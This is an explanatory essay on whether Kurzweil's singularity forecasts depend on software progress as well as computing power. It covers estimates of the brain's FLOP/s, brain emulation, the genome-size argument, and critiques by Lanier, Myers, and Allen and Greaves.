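# Does the singularity depend on software as well as computing power? Kurzweil's assumption and the state of brain emulation

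## What the singularity argument asks of hardware and software

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technical change too fast for people to foresee or control. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen: a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word in the 1980s and 1990s. The best-known dates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would occur by 2045.

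Forecasts of Kurzweil's kind rest on an argument in four steps:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially.
2. At some date it passes the computing capacity of a human brain.
3. Software turns that computing power into intelligence of a human level.
4. Intelligent machines take over the work of improving machines, and progress speeds up further.

Hardware trends bear directly on the first step. In *The Singularity*, an interview on the website Edge, Kurzweil traced the growth of computing from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to the integrated circuit, with a new technology taking over whenever an old one stopped improving. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, charts computing speed per dollar over some eighty years. The blog review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) fits a trend line to that chart and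 finds a doubling every 18.4 months, or a tenfold gain about every five years. The second step then needs only an estimate of the brain's computing power, because the trend will eventually reach any finite figure if growth continues.

Hardware trends alone do not support the third step, because a faster chip runs the same program in less time without improving it. Kurzweil conceded this in the interview, saying that many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive within about twenty years but that the software was "more controversial". Without the software, he said, one would have only "an extremely fast calculator". He was still optimistic because he thought knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. In this argument, software means any method, written or learned, that turns computing power into intelligent behaviour, including the numbers inside a trained neural network.

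The fourth step has the same gap, because machines cannot take over research until the third step has happened. After that, hardware would matter a great deal. If computing power per dollar grew tenfold every five years, the money that ran one human-level machine researcher would run ten of them after five years and a hundred after ten.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave hardware a larger role than this. *Power and Presence* (1998) holds that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap computers with enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. According to his retrospective note *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the computers available to robotics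 stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) until around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS by the middle of that decade, and robots then began to manage tasks such as driving long distances fast. This is decent evidence that slow machines had been holding the programs back, but much weaker evidence that fast machines were enough, because programmers kept working on the software during the same period.

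### Neurons, spikes and operations

Quantifying the second step requires some basic neuroscience. A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion of them. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the outgoing one. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron.

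The signal is mostly electrical. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, a brief pulse, or spike, runs down the axon. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists summarise the size of that push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and many researchers think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

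Computing is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Older authors counted "instructions" or "calculations", which convert into FLOPs only roughly. The figures below mix these units, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

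A simulation of a brain matches its outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A program that recognised faces as well as a person does, by whatever method, would simulate that ability. An emulation would have to contain working counterparts of the neurons, or groups of neurons, that recognise faces in the brain. The distinction affects estimates of the computing power required, because an emulation can need vastly more than a simulation.

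### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's capacity is to multiply the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce each spike's effect. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) worked through this method at length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than thirty experts. His central calculation has three inputs.

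| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes arriving per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The low estimate is based on 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) synapses, each receiving one spike every ten seconds, with one operation per spike. That gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s. The high estimate is based on 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second at each synapse, and 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

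The synapse count is uncertain because synapses are tiny and hard to count. The firing rate is better constrained than one might expect, because spikes use energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, which put the cortical average at 0.16 spikes per second and found that an average of 1.8 per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some experts nonetheless use rates nearer ten per second, which would raise the top of the range by a further factor of ten.

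The third input contributes as much to the spread as the other two combined and is the least grounded in measurement. One operation per spike is enough if a spike matters only because it adds the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage. A hundred would cover a published estimate of 40 operations for how a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, with room left for complications. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range too, though he counts this among his largest uncertainties.

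The three inputs rest on an assumption not listed in the table, that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a time step of one millisecond, even one operation per synapse per step comes to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The estimate also depends on which model of neuron firing is used. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple units of artificial neural networks would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, would need about 10¹⁷. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single, very detailed model neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the choice of neuron model alone can change the estimate by eight orders of magnitude.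 Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations include more detail than is needed to reproduce the brain's abilities, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree. But he reports no consensus, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low figures.

Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%. Physics provides a rough check on the upper end. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a brain that runs on about 20 watts could erase only about 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith does not think this conclusively limits the FLOP/s required, but he finds it unlikely that the true requirement is higher.

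These are all estimates of how much computing power is sufficient. The minimum may be lower, because the brain may not perform a task in the way that needs the least computation.

### Kurzweil's figure and Moravec's retina

Kurzweil's estimates use the same multiplication with a different firing rate. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the "20 million billion" of the Edge interview. In *The Singularity Is Near* he used 10¹⁶. One derivation in that book again starts from 10¹⁴ connections and assumes that each can reset in five milliseconds. But the reset time only sets the maximum rate at which a connection could act. If Lennie's energy budget is even roughly right, real synapses receive spikes at less than a hundredth of that rate. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10¹⁴.

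Kurzweil himself later arrived at 10¹⁴ by a different method. In his 2012 book, he divided the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, into small "pattern recognizers". He allowed 3,000 calculations per cycle for each and 100 cycles per second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, a blog review, he gives 10¹⁴ again in the 2024 book. A review is weak evidence of a book's contents, but the figure matches his 2012 estimate.

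Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on the retina rather than on counting spikes. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled the figure up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

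The estimate depends mostly on the multiplier. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version in which Moravec began with the same 10⁹ for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10¹³. The round counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million neurons in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹².

The estimate also depends on what the retina is assumed to compute. Moravec counted edge and motion detection. More recent neural networks are built to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and when Carlsmith scaled those up to a whole brain, he got between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He gives these results little weight, partly because nobody has shown that networks of that size are necessary. Moravec's figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he acknowledged was probably too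 few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that imitate the collective behavior of groups of a thousand neurons.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on the subject expected emulation to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Kurzweil likewise allowed for up to 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a copy faithful enough to preserve a particular personality. The figures of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ that some forecasts give for "the brain" are therefore estimates of what it takes to match a brain's abilities, not to copy one.

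### What the machines can supply

This disagreement has a limited effect on the singularity argument. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing every five years, then an error of a factor of ten in the brain's capacity shifts the date when computers match it by five years. Carlsmith's whole range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, corresponds to about twenty years of progress, and Kurzweil's revision from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ to about ten. The trend is not perfectly steady (Kurzweil's own chart has a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988), but exponential growth still limits how much a bad hardware estimate changes the date, and it does not do the same for the software step.

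Computers have already reached Carlsmith's range. When he wrote in 2020, Nvidia's V100 AI chip cost around $10,000 and could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the bottom of his range and a tenth of his central figure of 10¹⁵. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the top of the range. Chips have become faster since. If the price trend in Kurzweil's chart had continued, $10,000 would buy about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026, a little more than the central figure.

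These are peak rates, however, or nearly so. A chip reaches its peak only when all its arithmetic units are constantly busy, and in practice they often sit idle while data arrives from memory. The estimates for the brain leave out this delay, and Carlsmith assumes that memory is ample and access to it fast enough. Moravec also estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need one byte of storage each, or 100 terabytes in total, and large brain simulations have been limited by memory as well as by arithmetic. A computer whose peak rate matches the brain's estimated FLOP/s may therefore fall well short of running a program that needs that full rate.

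Creating a program can take far more computing power than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. At its peak rate, a V100 could label 10,000 pictures in a second but would need more than a day to train the classifier, even with the design and the training pictures already available.

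There are four main views on where the software of intelligence will come from. Kurzweil expects software to keep pace with hardware as neuroscientists work out the brain's methods and engineers reuse them. Critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves reply that software will lag, because the more closely people study the brain, the more they find to explain. Advocates of brain emulation propose scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings without first understanding them. Others expect that training, given enough computing power and data, will produce methods that nobody knew how to write.

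## Kurzweil's case that software will keep pace

Kurzweil (2001) defended his assumption about software in *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had complained that software stays unwieldy and brittle while processors and memories improve exponentially, and that forecasters such as Kurzweil simply assumed the software for intelligence would appear. Kurzweil agreed that brain-scale hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, but he proposed to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods by measuring it. He expected the hardware to cost $1,000 by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come in perhaps 2040 or 2050.

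In part of his reply, Kurzweil pointed to ordinary software, such as programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients with very few failures. He also compared a $5,000 speech-recognition package from 1985, which had a 1,000-word vocabulary and could not process continuous speech, with a $50 package from 2001, which had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could. These examples rebut the complaint that software does not improve, but they leave open whether anyone can write a program as intelligent as a person, since a product can improve every year at a much narrower task.

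Kurzweil based that larger claim on improvements in brain scanning, models of individual brain regions, programs that learn, and the small size of the human genome. He expected engineers to combine lessons from reverse-engineering the brain with other methods, and he did not think reverse-engineering was the only route to human-level AI.

### From scans to models

Kurzweil thought that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year, like computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that researchers could already freeze a brain, slice it thinly and image each slice, though too slowly to be practical. He expected scanners outside the skull to become sharper. By about 2030, he expected robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close by. He thought engineers could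 extract a brain region's method without copying each connection, because the wiring within a region is repetitive.

His favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project, which met its goal of finishing within fifteen years. Early on, biochemists spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many of them dismissed that goal. At a constant speed the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubles, the total grows as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, and passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year.

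This is a good precedent for scanning but a weaker one for reverse-engineering, because nobody had to understand one stretch of DNA to read the next. A brain scan shows how neurons connect, but someone still has to work out what the connected neurons do. Kurzweil claimed that this modelling work ran "only slightly behind" the supply of scans. His case that software will keep pace depends heavily on that claim, which Allen and Greaves later disputed. His main evidence for it was a computer model of hearing.

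### Lloyd Watts's model of hearing

The inner ear turns sound into nerve signals, which the brain then processes along several pathways at once. Some cells respond to sudden onsets. A cluster of neurons called the medial superior olive compares when a sound reaches each ear, which helps to locate the source. A neighbouring cluster compares the sound's loudness at each ear, and the midbrain combines the results. The engineer Lloyd Watts used studies of these cell types and their connections to write software that models more than a dozen such regions, with five parallel pathways.

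According to Kurzweil, the program ran in real time and reproduced the signals at each intermediate stage as well as the final result. If so, it was an emulation at the level of brain regions and not just a simulation of hearing. In a later interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website (*Kurzweil, Ray*), he said that the developers had given the model listening tests designed for people and that its results were very similar to theirs. A speech recogniser that used Watts's software as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no earlier recogniser had done. He also said that efficient models of this kind needed about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could in theory perform.

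This is evidence that engineers can turn knowledge of the brain into useful software, but its strength is hard to judge because Kurzweil's 2001 essays give no test scores. The choice of region also matters, because most of the parts Watts modelled lie in the brainstem and midbrain, where a cell's job can be as definite as comparing two arrival times. It is much less obvious what a region involved in planning or language computes, and a modeller who does not know that has no clear target.

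Kurzweil treated modelling the remaining brain regions as more of the same work. In the Edge interview of about 2001, he said that researchers had very detailed mathematical models of "several dozen" regions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he counted "a couple dozen" out of several hundred and expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. If a couple of dozen means 24 and several hundred means 300, the number of modelled regions had to grow 12.5-fold in twenty years, or double about every five and a half years, which is much slower than the yearly doubling he claimed for scanning. But his two rough counts show no growth between 2001 and 2005. The calculation also assumes that the remaining regions are no harder to model than the ones researchers chose first.

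Kurzweil also had evidence at a smaller scale. Researchers in San Diego connected electronic neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a wholly biological one. The result supports the researchers' mathematical model of those neurons, but it provides little evidence about the function of a region containing millions of neurons.

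Some people doubted that the project could succeed even in principle. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's presumably is. Kurzweil answered that researchers had already modelled neurons and substantial brain regions, and that these models were rapidly becoming more complex. This is a reasonable answer to the claim of impossibility, especially since many researchers can divide up a mechanism that none of them could understand as a whole, but it doesn't establish how long the work would take.

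### Programs that learn

Kurzweil specialised in pattern recognition and thought its methods would spare programmers from writing out every rule of intelligent behaviour. He named neural networks, Markov models (which represent a sequence such as speech by the probabilities of moving from one state to the next) and genetic algorithms (which vary candidate solutions and keep the best). With these methods, the programmer writes a procedure that learns from examples, and the procedure sets the numbers that determine how the finished program behaves.

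Kurzweil described how his team trained a speech recogniser by playing thousands of hours of recorded speech to one research computer and correcting its errors over several years. Any other computer could then copy the trained patterns in seconds. He thought this kind of training also answered Lanier's worry about brittleness, because a program can become more complex through learning without a matching increase in hand-written rules that might conflict.

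Kurzweil said that these learning methods were no easy short cut. He rejected the idea of programming intelligence link by link, as in Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. He also rejected the idea of starting a huge genetic algorithm and waiting for intelligence to evolve. He agreed with Lanier's objection that such a search would get stuck at a solution that is better than its near neighbours but far from the best. The methods therefore needed a good design to start from, and he expected the brain to provide much of it. He did not show that the design had to come from the brain. If a fairly plain network would do, engineers would need much less neuroscience than his plan called for.

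### The size of the genome

Kurzweil thinks the brain's starting design is simple enough to copy because the genome is small. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil used the round figure of 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition (one sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times), and he estimated that removing the redundancy leaves only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than the size of Microsoft Word.

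Kurzweil's estimate has varied. In his other 2001 essay, it was about 100 million bytes. A press account of a talk he gave in 2010, which readers quoted on the technology site Slashdot (2010), gave 25 million bytes for the brain alone and equated them with a million lines of code. These differences hardly affect the argument, since even the full 800 million bytes would be tiny compared with a description of an adult brain. Just recording which of 100 billion neurons each of 100 trillion connections leads to would take about 500 trillion bytes, at about 5 bytes per connection.

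According to Kurzweil, the genome can produce something so much larger than itself because it specifies processes rather than the finished wiring. Growth begins with much randomness, and experience then organises the connections. His argument therefore applies only to the design of a brain that has not yet learned anything. He accepted that a machine with such a design would need an education, but thought this could take weeks or days.

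P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the argument after reading press reports of the 2010 talk. Myers argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that a genome does not describe a brain apart from the development of an organism. Genes specify proteins, but a brain forms only when those proteins fold and interact inside cells, and when the cells signal to one another in an embryo that also responds to its surroundings. Someone with only the DNA sequence would have to work all of this out before they could learn anything from the sequence about how the brain is organised.

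Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its genome. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes his list of the studies he had in mind, including molecular studies of individual neurons, scans of connection patterns and studies of how clusters of neurons function. In another passage, quoted in *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010), he explains that he brought up the genome to rebut some theorists' claim that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He was using information theory to show that the brain's design could not be that complex.

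Kurzweil is right about strategy, as his 2001 essays show. Complexity is a harder question because, in information theory, the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. A compressed file can be short because the decompression program supplies much of what is needed to rebuild the original, and the living cell and its chemistry do the same for the genome. In Kurzweil's favour, the laws of chemistry are not specific to brains, and an embryo inherits no other known store of information comparable to its DNA. The inherited information specific to the brain is therefore probably not much greater than the genome.

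But this does not mean that engineers could write the design in a million lines. A program that used the genome itself would have to simulate the chemistry of an embryo, which would take enormous computing power and biological knowledge. To skip the chemistry, engineers would have to write down directly what it produces, and they cannot infer from the size of the genome how long a practical program would be. It might even be shorter than the genome, because many genes only keep cells alive.

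A short program can still be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, so knowing the length of the right one barely helps identify it.

Myers also compared the argument to counting transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must be simple. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he pointed out that a perfect emulator of the chip would not come with the game Halo: Reach. The comparison is a good objection to the view that the genome contains what an adult knows, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's view, because he expected the machine to learn those things. A child's brain does something like writing its own programs from experience, which a chip cannot do.

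### What the doubling times allow

Kurzweil believed that software improves more slowly than hardware. In his reply to Lanier, he estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. Over thirty years, these rates give the following gains.

| Quantity | Doubling time, as Kurzweil put it in 2001 | Growth in 30 years |
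|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | About 1 year | 2³⁰, about 1 billion |
| Brain scanning | 1 year | 2³⁰, about 1 billion |
| Productivity of software developers | About 6 years | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Size of neuron clusters that researchers could recreate | "Exponential", no rate given | Unknown |

Hardware would therefore outgrow software productivity by a factor of more than 30 million. The slower trend in Kurzweil's 2024 chart, a doubling every 18.4 months, would still multiply computing power per dollar by nearly 800,000 in the same period.

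Kurzweil based the six-year doubling time on his own forty years of writing software. He said that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three or four people working for three months is about ten, so the gain is roughly fourteenfold. Doubling every six years for 25 years would give a factor of 18. The estimate roughly agrees with the anecdote, but it is still one developer's impression.

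His speech-recognition example suggests a much faster rate. Over sixteen years, the price fell a hundredfold and the vocabulary grew a hundredfold. Multiplying the two gives a 10,000-fold improvement, or a doubling about every fourteen months. However, the later package ran on far faster computers and sold to a larger market. Isolating the contribution of better methods requires comparing programs on equal hardware, as in the linear-programming example Kurzweil cited in later debates.

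By Kurzweil's own figures, software improves more slowly than hardware, so it can keep pace only in the sense of arriving soon enough afterward. In 2001 he put this lag at about ten years. Higher programmer productivity would help a little. If programmers knew what to write, a job that would have taken 32,000 programmer-years in 2001 would take 1,000 in 2031.

That proviso matters more than the productivity. If Kurzweil was right that the brain's design fits into a program no larger than Microsoft Word, the main difficulty was knowing which program to write, since companies could already produce programs of that size. Under the 2001 plan, brain science had to supply most of that knowledge, and learning methods the rest. The schedule therefore depended on how fast neuroscientists came to understand the brain, and Kurzweil never gave a doubling time for that.

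He came nearest when he described how researchers had recreated the functions of single neurons, then of clusters of tens, hundreds and, by 2001, thousands. Going from a thousand neurons to the brain's 100 billion takes about 27 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would have led to 2028, very close to his date for the software. But he gave no evidence that the clusters were doubling in size every year, and if the parts of a larger cluster do different things, recreating it takes more than copying a smaller one.

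### How the case changed by 2024

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept the plan but moved the expected date for the software from around 2030 to the mid-2020s. In the questions and answers Kurzweil published for the book, he also described the purpose of brain science a little more loosely. Its main benefit would be to expand the toolkit of AI, so that engineers could build systems with human strengths such as pattern recognition, without necessarily copying a whole brain into a computer.

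A larger change came with *How to Create a Mind*, published in late 2012. In 2001 Kurzweil had insisted that the brain was not one big neural network but hundreds of regions with different neurons, wiring and methods. Now he argued that the whole neocortex, which he put at 80% of the human brain, runs a single algorithm. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), a Fortune interview about the book, Kurzweil estimated that there are some 300 million pattern recognizers, the units behind his 10¹⁴ estimate. Each is a module of about 100 neurons that learns a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. In reading, for example, low-level modules might detect the strokes of a letter, higher ones the letters, and even higher ones the words.

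If this theory were true, it would greatly reduce the work left for neuroscience, because one good model of a module would cover most of the brain. Yet Kurzweil's date hardly moved. Asked when a working artificial brain would exist, he told O'Keefe that he had consistently said 2029, and that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. If he had based the date on how much reverse-engineering remained, it should have changed when that amount fell from several hundred different regions to one repeated module. Its stability suggests that he relied more on a general confidence in exponential progress than on an estimate of the work.

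In the 2012 book, Kurzweil also proposed building the hierarchy from hidden Markov models, which were then used in much of speech recognition, and tuning it with genetic algorithms. He was unimpressed by neural networks. The autumn the book came out, a neural network with many layers won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This approach, known as deep learning, soon became dominant in speech recognition and translation as well.

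In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil embraced deep learning and kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He explained that neural networks had disappointed for decades because computers were too slow to train them at the necessary size, and he presented networks with many layers as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex. He had already named neural networks in 2001 among the methods that would make software less brittle. But deep networks only loosely resemble the neocortex, and engineers did not need region-by-region models like Watts's to build them. Kurzweil's assumption was now about training rather than neuroscience. He gave cheap computing power, which he had earlier called insufficient without knowledge of the brain, as the main reason the software had begun to work.

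## The case that software and understanding lag behind

Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that software improves more slowly than hardware, but his critics thought the gap was much wider than he did. Jaron Lanier doubted that people were getting much better at writing large programs. In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that anyone would know by 2045 which program to write.

### Why large programs turn brittle

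Moore's law refers to the steady improvement of computer chips, which by Lanier's estimate doubled the speed of computing for the same money about every year and a half. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it has used up the extra capacity. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 this took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was far faster in every respect, he had to leave it running overnight.

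Part of Lanier's explanation is that, for many problems, the number of steps grows faster than the amount of data. If a program compares every item with every other item, ten times as many items require about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a computer that is ten times as fast still takes ten times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read the disks, so a fuller disk could take longer to index however fast the processor was.

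Lanier thought brittleness was a primary cause as well. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote, meaning that a small error can stop a program that is otherwise correct. As a program grows, more of it is old code written for other purposes, and programmers spend more of their effort on subtle incompatibilities between the pieces. When chips get faster, programmers have less time to make the code easier for their successors, because companies rush out new versions to exploit each improvement.

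He left open whether these problems come from human error or from the nature of software. He thought this was the most important question about the future of humanity if forecasts like Kurzweil's had any credibility, because someone would have to write the program that sets off the singularity. In his view, humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".

Lanier saw some reason in biology to suspect that the trouble was intrinsic. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw the same trade-off in computers. Programmers can write a small web program quickly, but it never differs much from other small web programs, while the operating system underneath changes slowly. He therefore doubted a scenario he attributed to some colleagues, in which a neural network running on Linux, a free operating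 system, becomes large and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite Linux. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone's job would be maintaining computers.

The aircraft-landing and patient-monitoring programs in Kurzweil's reply are good counterexamples to the claim that complex software must be brittle. But engineers can specify each program's narrow task in advance and test the program at great expense. Nobody can yet write such a specification for intelligence.

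Kurzweil blamed slow interfaces on users, who keep demanding more functions, and he invited Lanier to do real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He had a better reply to the mathematical point. The brain works in real time, with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so some method of thinking must exist that does not bog down. But knowing that a method exists is far from having found it, and Lanier had said only that Moore's law would not outrun the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

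Lanier's argument about fast and slow layers has held up less well than his account of ordinary programs. The neural networks behind current AI systems mostly run on Linux, and they have acquired a wide range of abilities without anyone having to rewrite it. A trained network is also less brittle than a hand-written program in at least one sense, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and small errors in a few of them usually make little difference. Programmers still surround these networks with conventional code, which is as brittle as before.

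### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in the magazine *Technology Review* in October 2011. They granted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would take far longer than Kurzweil's date of 2045 allowed. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a 2015 summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, sets out their argument in roughly this form:

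1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a duplicate of a brain, or from the invention of something equivalent from scratch.
3. Nobody is likely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
4. Nobody is likely to duplicate a brain by 2045.
5. Nobody is likely to invent an equivalent from scratch by 2045.
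6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough, and the three routes listed seem to cover every source of software. The dispute is about the forecasts. Even if each route is unlikely to succeed, one of them might still do so. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of success by 2045, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The case that software will lag is much stronger if a single obstacle blocks all three routes, and Allen and Greaves thought one did, because so little was known about how cognition works.

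Allen and Greaves also objected that Kurzweil's exponential "laws" are claims that past rates of progress predict future ones, not physical laws, and that they "will work until they don't" (*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011, a blog post that quotes both sides at length). They added that nobody could create sufficiently advanced software without first understanding human cognition scientifically.

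They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that collects passages from the essay, quotes their view that progress in brain science "rarely resembles an orderly, inexorable march to the truth". Slow laboratory work alternates with unpredictable insights, and occasionally a new theory makes scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. According to AI Impacts, the essay's examples included the discovery of long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense activity), the arrangement of cortical neurons in columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself).

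### The complexity brake and the anatomy of a bird

Allen and Greaves coined the term "complexity brake" for a more general obstacle. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need increasingly specialised knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories in more complex ways. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they apply this to the brain, arguing that the closer researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand.

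The complexity brake could operate even if knowledge grew exponentially. Suppose what neuroscientists know doubles every ten years, and what they think they need to know doubles too. After thirty years they would know eight times as much, but still the same fraction of what they think they need to know. However, estimates of the brain's complexity cannot keep growing forever, because the brain is finite and is not itself getting more complex.

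A forecast for 2045 therefore depends on how much researchers still have to discover and how fast they are discovering it. AI Impacts argues that the essay's qualitative claims offer too little support for a conclusion about a particular date. Judging those claims would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. The criticism applies equally to Kurzweil, who gave no growth rate for our understanding of the brain.

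Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected the same month that duplicating a brain might not require understanding it, because scanning makes it possible to simulate systems that nobody understands.

Allen and Greaves had anticipated the objection with an analogy, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. If programmers wanted to simulate a bird's ability to fly in various conditions, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient". They would also need to know how the bird's parts function together. Similarly, a scan might show every neuron and connection in a brain without showing how each neuron responds to its inputs. Inferring how neurons behave from their structure and connections is the structure-to-function problem. A copy needs an accurate model of each kind of part, although Cannon is right that it needs no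 theory of cognition.

The analogy gives less support to their claim about inventing an equivalent from scratch. Engineers built aircraft without simulating a bird. They needed some knowledge of flight, but the Wright brothers got much of theirs by testing model wings in a wind tunnel, before anyone had a good mathematical theory of wings. Perhaps engineers could also find working methods for AI by trial and measurement, and explain them later.

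### Kurzweil's reply about repeated structure

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, because Allen's essay cited only a 2001 article. He defended his exponential law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and Kurzweil thought the same was true of single inventions and overall technical progress.

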